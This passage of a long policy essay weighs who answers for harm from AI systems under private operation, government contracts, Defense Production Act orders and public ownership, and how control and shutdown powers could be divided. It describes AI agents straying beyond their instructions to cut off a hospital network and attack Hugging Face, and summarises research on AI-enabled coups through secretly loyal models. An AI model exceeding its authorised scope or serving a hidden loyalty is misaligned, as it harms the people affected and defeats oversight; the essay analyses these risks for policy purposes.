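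The Yearsley defence fails if the contractor exceeds its instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had approved recruiting text messages only for people who had agreed to receive them, but the contractor's messages also went to people who had not. The Supreme Court refused to protect the contractor. An AI agent that leaves the networks it was supposed to search looks similar. The defence depends on whether the government authorised the harmful act, and nobody authorised an attack on a hospital, so it probably would not help the developer to argue that it followed its instructions and only the agent strayed.

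#### Designs the government approved

A separate defence covers products that a company makes to a government design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the military's contract required one that opened outwards. The Court held that a manufacturer escapes liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of but the government did not.

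An agency that buys ordinary Claude gets no special design, so *Boyle* would rarely help Anthropic. A customised model is a harder case because nobody can write precise specifications for billions of weights, but an agency can specify how the model should behave. If the Pentagon approved in writing removing a refusal that would have kept the agent away from hospitals, Anthropic could fairly say that the Pentagon had chosen the dangerous feature. Anthropic would first have to show that it had disclosed the risks it knew about, and this requirement gives developers a useful reason to tell the government about such risks.

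#### The bombing at Bagram

The case closest to a straying AI agent is *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, which concerns a human employee and which the Supreme Court decided on 22 April 2026. Fluor provided services at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The army required contractors to hire Afghans, and it interviewed and approved Ahmad Nayeb although it knew he had been involved with the Taliban. In 2016 he built a bomb inside the base and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him and suffered permanent brain injuries, sued Fluor for negligent supervision. An army investigation had found that Fluor let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need and walk around unescorted for nearly an hour.

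A lower court had dismissed the case, ruling that federal law blocks such claims against contractors that take part in combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding six to three that Hencely could sue because, as he described the facts, the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. The army had required Fluor to employ Afghans, but not to leave this one unsupervised.

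If an AI developer supervises its agents for a government agency, the agency's approval of the model would not excuse the developer for ignoring alarms, just as the army's approval of Nayeb did not excuse Fluor. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, a contractor that wants federal law to block a lawsuit will now have to connect its conduct closely to a specific federal policy. The families in *Koohi* also lost their claims against the makers of the *Vincennes*'s weapons system. That part of the decision is harder to defend after *Hencely*, unless the military chose the feature that failed.

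Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the army, so lawyers would question commanders and demand sensitive documents, and a jury would judge military decisions. That is a serious problem in wartime. But the same process might be the hospital's only way to learn how an agency had used the AI, because a developer has a strong reason to show a court that the agency was at fault.

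The Supreme Court also confirmed that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other companies unless Congress prevents it. California could therefore apply its AI laws to a developer with a Pentagon contract, but it would lose that power over a developer that became a federal agency.

### The protection for obeying a DPA order

A developer acting under a DPA order has another possible defence. Under section 4557 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, no one is liable for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This would be especially valuable to a company that obeyed a doubtful order under protest, because *Yearsley* gives no protection when the government lacked authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025)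 lists section 4557 among four sections that do not expire if Congress fails to renew the rest of the Act.

The scope of section 4557 is much less certain. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), about Agent Orange, a weedkiller that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. The government used the DPA to make chemical companies produce it, prescribed the formula, and told them to mark the drums with an orange band but not to describe the contents in any other way. Veterans who blamed the chemical for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled for $180 million in 1984. Two of them, Hercules and Thompson, then asked the government to reimburse them. Thompson argued that section 4557 amounted to a promise to cover its losses.

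The companies lost six to two. The Court held that the section "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity", so a company can use it to fight a claim but not to make the government reimburse it. The veterans could not sue the government either, because the Court has barred soldiers' claims for injuries that arise from their service. The government paid nothing in these lawsuits, although it had ordered and sprayed the product.

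The justices did not decide which claims section 4557 blocks. The Justice Department argued that the section blocks only claims by customers whose orders arrive late or not at all because the government's order came first. It pointed out that Congress wrote the section to accompany the power to put government orders first, and that making a product for the government does not by itself make the product more dangerous. The department's brief cites several lower courts that rejected a broader reading, including one that held Hercules responsible under environmental law.

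Some evidence also supports a broader reading. A similar law from 1942 covered only defaults "under any contract or order", and Congress left out those words when it wrote the DPA in 1950. A Senate report two years later described protection from liability "under contract or otherwise". The Justice Department replied that Congress would have been more explicit if it had meant to change injury law so drastically. The Department's view seems better, though companies can point to the words "directly or indirectly" to support the broader reading.

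The result for an AI developer depends on how the harm happened:

- **The order takes the hospital's place in the queue.** Anthropic has to give the military so much computing power that the hospital's security service goes offline. Section 4557 protects Anthropic on either reading.
- **The order removes a safeguard.** Anthropic trains out a refusal because the government told it to, and an agent then attacks the hospital. The broad reading protects Anthropic. On the narrow one, it has to rely on *Boyle*.
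- **The order only requires supply.** The agent strays for reasons unrelated to the order. Anthropic could say that the agent would never have been near the hospital without the order, but the same fault could have appeared in any customer's agent.

Section 4557 therefore probably does not cover an act that nobody ordered. A court that read "indirectly" broadly enough to cover such an act would free developers from responsibility for every defect in a compelled product. A cautious developer would ask for a written promise of reimbursement before complying. Existing statutes already allow officials to give such promises to some defence contractors, and Congress created a special scheme for nuclear accidents in 1957.

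### What the public gains from state control

The Constitution restricts the government but mostly leaves private companies alone. The First Amendment does not stop Anthropic from turning away a customer whose politics it dislikes, but it would stop a federal agency that offered Claude to the public from doing the same.

The Constitution also requires the government, but not a private company, to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's benefits or property, and this can force the government to explain an automated decision. When Idaho cut the Medicaid budgets of some adults with developmental disabilities, it refused to reveal the formula it used to set them, calling it a trade secret. A federal judge ordered the state to disclose the formula, and in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) found the budget system arbitrary and unconstitutional.

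Constitutional rights are less useful after an accident. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), a prisoner had slipped on a pillow that a guard left on the stairs, and the Supreme Court held that negligence alone does not violate the right to a fair procedure. The hospital's claim would fail for the same reason if an agency's AI had cut off its network by mistake. It would have a better case if officials had deliberately let an AI decide which hospitals to disconnect.

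Two federal laws add to these rights. The Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic used against the Pentagon, would let the hospital challenge an agency's reasons for a decision and ask a court to block it, but not to award damages. A court would be unlikely to accept "the model recommended it" as an adequate reason. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records without saying why.

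Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far public accountability can go and how long it can take. From 2015 the government used an automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The demands had no legal basis. A class action led to a settlement worth more than A$1 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts. A royal commission later questioned former ministers in public under oath. But its report came out in 2023, more than three years after the government stopped using the calculation and a year after voters removed that government.

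### When a company counts as the government

A company does not become bound by the Constitution just because it depends on public money. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school got at least 90% of its budget from public funds, but the Supreme Court treated its decision to dismiss teachers as private. A developer that sold its model only to the Pentagon would normally still be a private company. But if officials force a company to make a decision, the Court treats that decision as state action, meaning the government's own conduct. An order under the Defense Production Act could therefore make Anthropic's compliance state action, but probably not an attack that an AI agent carried out without government orders.

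Companies that the government creates and controls are different. The artist Michael Lebron sued Amtrak, the national passenger railway, under the First Amendment after it refused to display his political work on a billboard in New York's Penn Station. Amtrak replied that it was a private company, and the law that created it did say it was not a government agency.

In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for constitutional purposes. Congress had created it by a special law to pursue public goals, and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors, with the president appointing six of the nine at the time. The law said Amtrak was not a government agency, which could determine whether it had sovereign immunity but could not exempt it from the Constitution. Lebron, who had sued after Amtrak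 rejected his political billboard advertisement, still lost because a lower court later upheld Amtrak's policy of refusing political advertisements there.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would fall far short of this test. Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership of half of every large AI company comes closer to meeting it. The commission's stake would be permanent and would serve public goals, and its votes might win most of the board seats. But Congress would not have created these companies, and the government would have no guaranteed right to a majority of directors. A court could reasonably decide either way, though it would probably treat a company as private if its board were split evenly between public and private directors.

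Temporary control is not enough to make a company part of the government either. The government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008 to save it from collapse. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that Fannie Mae was still not part of the government, because the arrangement was not permanent. If a president seized an AI developer for the length of an emergency and directed its managers, the Constitution might therefore not bind the company, though it would still bind the officials giving the orders.

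### How secrecy reduces these gains

The government can withhold many of its own internal discussions from the public, along with properly classified records and trade secrets it has obtained from a company. The Freedom of Information Act generally does not cover records that a private company keeps for itself, so an agency that leaves its AI agents' logs with the developer may have little to release. Nationalising the developer would bring those logs under the Act, which covers government-controlled corporations, but officials could then withhold the logs by classifying them.

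Secrecy can also defeat a lawsuit. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the air force withhold the report without showing it to the judge. When the report became public about half a century later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance but contained little about the secret equipment. The government can use the same state secrets privilege in a lawsuit against a contractor, and courts have sometimes dismissed the whole case because of it.

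A military AI would make this problem worse. Since Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, the Pentagon alone would hold most of the evidence about a failure. Secrecy can be justified to protect details of an operation, but it also protects officials from embarrassment. Congress could require the agency to give the full logs to independent investigators with security clearances and to publish a summary. The agency would then no longer be the only judge of its own mistake, though the hospital still might not receive any money.

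### Commanders and unforeseen acts

The people in charge of a military system can face criminal charges. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of war crimes that subordinates committed. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires the commander to have had effective control over the forces, to have known or had reason to know about the crimes, and to have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it applied an early version of the doctrine to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom it executed in 1946.

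Command responsibility fits AI badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a model cannot commit one. Prosecutors would instead have to examine the commander's own conduct. A commander who released an AI agent knowing that it could not tell a hospital's network from an army's might be guilty of an unlawful attack. But if careful tests had shown no sign of the problem, convicting the commander would punish them for bad luck.

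That excuse weakens after the first failure. Once commanders have a report that an agent attacked a civilian network, they can foresee that it might do so again, and they should restrict the agent or stop using it. This works only if the reports reach them, which did not happen reliably at OpenAI last summer.

Military mistakes rarely lead to prosecution. In October 2015, for example, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building, and their targeting system had directed them to an empty field. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. It said the attack was not a war crime because the crew did not know they were firing on a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent investigation and did not get one.

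Removing a commander is easier than convicting one, because the American military can relieve an officer when superiors lose confidence in his or her judgement, without proving a crime. It often relieves the captain of a ship that runs aground, even if someone else was steering. The military could do the same to an officer whose AI system causes serious harm. That would be unfair if the officer had no say over the system's design or limits, so the officials who approved the system should face removal as well.

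### The hospital's network under five arrangements

Suppose again that the agent strays and cuts off the hospital's network. The table shows who answers for each position the agent could be in. It assumes that the hospital is American, that there is no combat, and that the public shareholder is the commission Sanders proposed.

| Arrangement | Whom the hospital can sue | Who must explain | Who can be dismissed | Who can stop the system |
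|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private operation | The company | The company, in court or under safety laws | The chief executive, by the directors | The company, or a court |
| Government contract | The United States, for an employee's negligence; the company, for faults the agency did not specify or authorise | The agency, to Congress and the courts; the company, in court | The agency's head, by the president; the chief executive, by the directors | The agency; also the company, if it hosts the model |
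| DPA order | The same two, but the company may cite section 4557 | The officials who issued the order; the company, in court | The officials, by the president; the chief executive, by the directors | The officials; the company only at the risk of prosecution |
| Half public ownership | The company, but not the government as shareholder | The company; the commission, for its votes | The chief executive, by a board the commission may control | The company's managers or board |
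| Full state ownership | The United States or the state company, depending on the law that sets it up | Its managers and the officials above them, subject to secrecy | The managers, usually by the president or a board he appoints | The managers, the officials above them or Congress |

If the company operates the system privately, the hospital can sue it under the ordinary rules of liability, and the company has no immunity. A government contract adds the agency as a second defendant, but the agency would say that the company built a faulty model, and the company would say that the agency set a careless task. *Hencely* helps the hospital because the company cannot escape liability merely by pointing to its contract.

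A DPA order could leave the hospital worst off. The government would probably be immune because issuing the order is a policy choice. If a court read section 4557 broadly, the company would be immune too, and no one would compensate the hospital. The people who understood the model best would be committing a crime if they wilfully stopped supplying it, even if they thought it was dangerous.

If the public owned half of the company, the hospital's claim would change very little. In 1824 the Supreme Court held that a bank did not share Georgia's immunity just because Georgia owned some of the bank's shares. The hospital could sue the company in the usual way, and the public would bear half of the loss through its shares.

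With full state ownership, much depends on what Congress writes in the founding law. If the developer becomes part of an ordinary agency, the hospital has to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act and get past its exceptions. Congress could instead copy the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company that can "sue and be sued". In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), a fishing boat had hit a power line that the Authority's workers were raising from a river, killing one man and badly injuring another. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to apply the discretionary-function exception. It held that the Authority is generally liable for its commercial work as a private power company would be, and can claim immunity only in rare cases involving governmental work.

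If a state AI company on that model were selling a security service, it would have to answer the hospital's claim much as Anthropic would. It might still be immune if it had been defending the country's networks, which no private company does in quite the same way. Under *Lebron*, it would also have to respect the Constitution.

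## The case for public and for private control

The simplest argument for public control is that a state-owned AI company would have to respect the Constitution, and voters could eventually replace the politicians in charge of it, whereas they can't replace Elon Musk at SpaceX. Opponents reply that a government with the best AI in the world might no longer need to care what voters want.

### An owner as powerful as the state

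Ackerman bases his call for nationalisation largely on the developers' own claims. If AI is as vital to national security as they say when they want public money, he reasons, it is too important to leave to a few billionaires. He stated the principle in an earlier essay, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*: "The only commensurate power is that of the state." Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, adds that the owners should get no compensation, a demand that would conflict with the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation.

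In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, imagined a private company that had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military (quoted in Gruber, 2026). He says the government would have every incentive to destroy that company. If AI becomes comparably powerful, he thinks either Anthropic will leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Dario Amodei.

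Thompson accepts that current models are nowhere near that powerful. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he meant to describe how power works, not to endorse what the Pentagon did. Predicting that the state will crush a rival does not show that it should. The journalist Nilay Patel called the essay a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations, since elected leaders should set defence policy.

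thezvi, in *AI #158*, has a good answer to Gruber, which is that nobody disputes that the Pentagon is in charge. Anthropic only refuses to let its own product do certain things, and the Pentagon can do them some other way if the law allows. This works as long as there is another way. With a dominant system there would not be one, and the owner's refusal would decide what the army could do, much as Musk's did near Crimea. Even then the state would not have to own the company. A law that compelled supply on terms set by Congress would also end the owner's veto.

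Bernie Sanders makes a different argument for public ownership in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He says that developers built their models from the work of millions of people without permission or payment, so the wealth should benefit everyone. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) replies that influencing an invention does not make someone its owner. If a developer used an author's book unlawfully, the obvious remedy is to pay the author, as Anthropic agreed to do in 2025 when it settled a claim over pirated books for $1.5 billion. An author's right to payment does not explain why a government commission should get votes in the company.

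Socialists disagree about this too. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI because it cheapens labour, and that public ownership would not change this.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

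Ackerman quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. No town would allow a chemical plant that posed such a risk, however useful its products were. Most of the people who would die are not Anthropic's customers and have not accepted even its terms of use.

Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and Ackerman himself suspects that some forecasts of this kind are meant to impress investors. But the argument does not need a figure that high, because even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths, far more than any private company could normally risk for profit. Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here* draws the same conclusion from the break-in at Hugging Face and raises the question of what would have happened if the agents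 had attacked the electric grid or water systems.

But lack of consent is a reason to limit the risk, whoever owns the company. If a government agency did the same training run, it would endanger the same people. Americans also make up only about 4% of humanity, so their votes cannot consent for the rest. A project run by several governments would deal with that objection better. The research group Forethought explored the idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but describes most of the series as work in progress that it has no plans to continue.

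Supporters of public ownership can answer that a public owner would be under less commercial pressure to take risks. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) note that people who feared corporate AI founded both companies, but market pressures came to control them. They propose nationalising the two companies if investors abandon them, though investors look unlikely to abandon Anthropic after its stock-market listing. But a state has its own reasons to hurry. A government would find it politically hard to pause a public project set up to beat China, even if the project had a comfortable lead.

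### Protecting the model from spies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could protect such a system from foreign intelligence services, and no private chief executive should have sole command of it. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes his scenario as a voluntary consortium of laboratories and cloud providers that Washington would organise for national security.

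No such consortium was publicly known by early December 2026. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has nevertheless begun, through equity stakes, export controls and dependence on public contracts. This uses the word loosely, because the owners still keep most of the profits and make most of the decisions. But Kalash is right that a government can gain a lot of control this way without voting to nationalise anything.

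Aschenbrenner's worry about spies is reasonable. A foreign agency can bribe or blackmail employees, and a company has no counter-intelligence service to stop it. But the government can help without owning the company. It could vet staff, share intelligence about attacks and make strict security a condition of training the largest models, as it already does for companies that handle military secrets. Developers would have a strong reason to comply, since their profits depend on being allowed to train these models.

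### A government that needs fewer people

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 the Soviet Union's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI agents did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a leader would have far fewer people to persuade.

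*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three routes to a seizure of power. A leader could replace officials with AI that obeys only him. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve one person's interests, and the model might still serve that person after the government deployed it. Or a small group could keep the strongest system to itself and use it to plan the takeover.

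These worries are the main reason Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging the West's developers into a single project would probably do more harm than good. A company with competitors has to sell its best models to keep up, so other people get them too, whereas a single project could withhold them. Fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty, and the project would probably work more closely with the president. Forethought calls this conclusion a best guess, but says no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

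All of this applies to private owners as well. OpenAI's employees brought Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, which AI agents would not have done. Private ownership also doesn't keep obedient AI away from the government, because the Pentagon can buy it under an "any lawful use" contract. The argument from people's cooperation is therefore an argument against anyone having sole command of the best system.

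A private company that depends on the state may not be much of a check on it either. *The Charter* (Herbst, 2026) describes how the defence company Anduril is building a submarine shipyard in Maryland with a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion. Trump said taxpayers would get a 40% stake in the yard. Herbst could not find out whether the stake carries any say in how the yard is run, and he wonders whether the government is taking over such firms or merging with them.

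Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that officials with a stake in a model would interfere with what it tells people. He cites Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. Thierer also expects officials to protect the companies they are responsible for. In the 1970s, the economist Alfred Kahn headed the board that set air routes and fares, and found it so devoted to protecting established airlines that he helped abolish it.

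The broadcaster and airline cases are both good examples of officials abusing or misusing their power. But the companies were privately owned, and that did not protect the broadcasters from Carr's threats. The cases therefore count against licensing AI companies at least as much as against government ownership of them.

### Rivals who talk and owners who refuse

Competing developers have the expertise to find each other's failures and a commercial reason to publicise them. The July 2026 attack gives this argument some support. Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not control, disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If one state project had included both companies, an official might have kept the attack secret.

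But companies have less reason to expose a weakness they share, and OpenAI says every major laboratory has identified the same challenge. Competition also encourages developers to cut corners, and each additional developer adds another chance of a catastrophic mistake. A single project would remove some of the pressure to cut corners, though Forethought expects teams within it to race each other. Well-enforced safety rules might reduce that pressure about as much among separate companies.

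An owner can also act as a check by refusing to supply the government. Dean Ball, whom the Hoover Institution (2026) introduces as the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, defends Anthropic's right to refuse. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), he agrees with the Pentagon that Amodei should not decide alone when autonomous weapons are ready. But he thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and bought from someone else. He thinks both political parties have started to use the government's power against companies they dislike, and counts roughly 12 to 20 investigations and regulatory actions against Musk's companies under President Biden.

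A refusal can do some good even if the owner is wrong, because it forces officials to defend their plans in public. In notes on an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, StationLM mentions Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, as an example of useful disobedience. In 1983 he correctly treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm.

Anthropic was easier to bypass than Petrov. Rozenshtein noted that Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work before Anthropic's deadline. Switching was still awkward. *Anthropic and the Department of War* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system, which the military was using in major operations, ran only on Claude. This complicates Ball's argument, because an owner's refusal restrains the government only if the owner is hard to replace, and that is also when the refusal looks most like an unelected veto.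 A refusal is easiest to defend when it delays officials for a few months and makes them explain themselves.

### What Altman, Karp and Musk said

Three prominent executives commented on nationalisation around the height of the Pentagon dispute. Futurism quotes Sam Altman as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. He had reason to sound cooperative, because OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Pentagon on the evening that Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and a government project could help pay for the computing power that OpenAI needs.

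Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, warned that the industry was inviting nationalisation if it planned to take white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. He meant this more as a threat to his peers than as a recommendation. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon endangered Maven, one of Palantir's most important products, because Maven depended on Claude.

Musk replied "Good point" to Karp on social media. He competes with Anthropic, but because he holds most of the votes in SpaceX, he would lose more control than almost anyone if the government took over the industry. He was probably agreeing with Karp's criticism of other companies, and his reply is little evidence of what he would accept for his own.

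By June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was arguing against even partial state ownership. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he isn't neutral. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Trump hinted favourably at public stakes around the same time. These statements are better evidence that the industry takes the possibility of nationalisation seriously than of whether it would be wise.

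### Letting Congress set the rules

Rozenshtein thinks Congress, rather than Anthropic or the Pentagon, should decide what military AI may do, because the values built into it are too important for a company or a cabinet secretary to settle in a contract negotiation. If Congress had already passed rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, he argues, Anthropic would have been much more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten it with the Defense Production Act.

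The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. thezvi believes both sides wanted to keep it. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, whereas a statute would bind the next secretary as well. A statute would also weaken an owner's claim to be protecting the public from a legal gap, since Congress would have answered the question.

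Rozenshtein's proposal is the most democratic answer to who should set the limits. It depends on Congress passing a law, though Congress had no visible part in the dispute, as Gruber complained at the time. It also depends on a president willing to sign that law and obey it, and on someone being able to see when a classified system broke the rules.

### The facts in dispute

People who disagree about ownership often disagree about what AI will be like. Thompson and Aschenbrenner are writing about a system with no close rival. Reason expects any such lead to fade, as Facebook's did. In the 2010s many politicians thought only the government could end Facebook's dominance, but younger users moved elsewhere, and in November 2025 a federal judge ruled that its parent company, Meta, had no monopoly in social networking. The comparison fits today's AI models quite well, because the leader changes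 every few months. It will fit much less well if models take over AI research, because the leading model could then design its own successor, which Facebook never did. If one developer's lead grew over several releases in a row, that would be good evidence for Thompson's side.

People also disagree about whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government expertise. But Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, and sooner. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

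Governments have failed to protect dangerous secrets before. The Manhattan Project was a single state programme with wartime secrecy, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. It spread by using a flaw that the National Security Agency had found, kept to itself and then lost control of. These failures show that Aschenbrenner cannot assume the state would be more secure, though they do not show that a private company would have done better.

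The third dispute is whether courts and legislatures can control a secret programme. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The war secretary asked him to drop the matter, and he did. The plant was making plutonium, and Truman learned the details only when he became president.

A more recent case is a little more encouraging. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government was monitoring them. That June Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that no law authorised the collection, and Congress voted within weeks to end it. Judges and legislators could act only after someone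 had broken the secrecy rules, and a programme staffed mainly by AI would have fewer people who could do that.

Ackerman, who helped report the Snowden documents for the Guardian, expects that a government could take over AI companies more easily because judges are reluctant to interfere in national-security cases. If they interfered anyway, he would consider adding justices to the Supreme Court. This is the weakest part of his plan, because the public would need independent judges to control the government once it owned the companies.

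### Dividing control

If nobody should have sole command, control has to be divided, and Forethought sketches two ways to divide it. A central project could train models and test their safety, but have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or private developers could keep training models, but need a central body's approval before making a significantly more capable one. Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit the developer's lead.

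Forethought acknowledges the main weakness of such schemes, which is that a very powerful project might ignore the rules. A government can also repeal a rule or decline to enforce it, but a competitor is harder to abolish because it has its own money and reasons to resist.

Another approach is to let one body run the system, a second stop it and a third investigate it. The United States does this in aviation, where airlines fly the planes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground them and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Congress also separated powers in nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it was too lenient.

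If a private company runs the AI, it is easier to keep the people who operate it separate from the people who are supposed to stop it. If the government runs it, the president will usually have power over both groups. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from within. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. Under a better arrangement, a company would run the system, an agency could halt it, and investigators who report to Congress could examine both. If the state had to run the system, the investigators should at least be able to ask a judge to stop it.

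Whoever can order a stop must also be able to carry it out without the operator's help. For a model that runs in rented data centres, the order could go directly to the cloud provider. This would work for most of Anthropic's computing today, although Google and Amazon are both investors in Anthropic and competitors, so their own interests might affect when they comply. It would not work if another copy of the weights were running elsewhere.

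The greatest danger of divided control is deadlock in an emergency. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the FAA let the planes keep flying for three days while it looked for a reason to ground them. By then, China, the European Union and many others had already done so. A similar delay with AI could be much worse, because OpenAI's agents carried out their entire attack on Hugging Face in about three days.

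A simple rule would prevent most deadlocks. Either the operator or the regulator can stop the system alone, but both must agree to restart it. This is a sensible default for a training run or a new release, where an unnecessary stop wastes money and a few weeks. The rule is more dangerous for a model that hospitals already depend on. The operator of such a model should have to keep an older one ready, so that a stop makes the service worse but doesn't end it.

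The hardest case is an AI that is defending a country's networks or shooting down missiles when somebody orders it to stop. A commander may need to keep it running despite the order. The law could allow this for a few hours, with an automatic investigation afterwards and a judge's approval for anything longer. Officials would be tempted to call every disagreement an emergency, as Hegseth arguably did when he skipped Anthropic's notice period. A short, fixed limit would make the exception harder to abuse.

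The rule is also less reliable for a dominant system. If the older model is far weaker and no competitor can replace the current one, the regulator will hesitate to order a shutdown. Forethought's proposal to make the leader share fairly recent weights would help, because the regulator could shut down one company's system and still have a good enough model to use.
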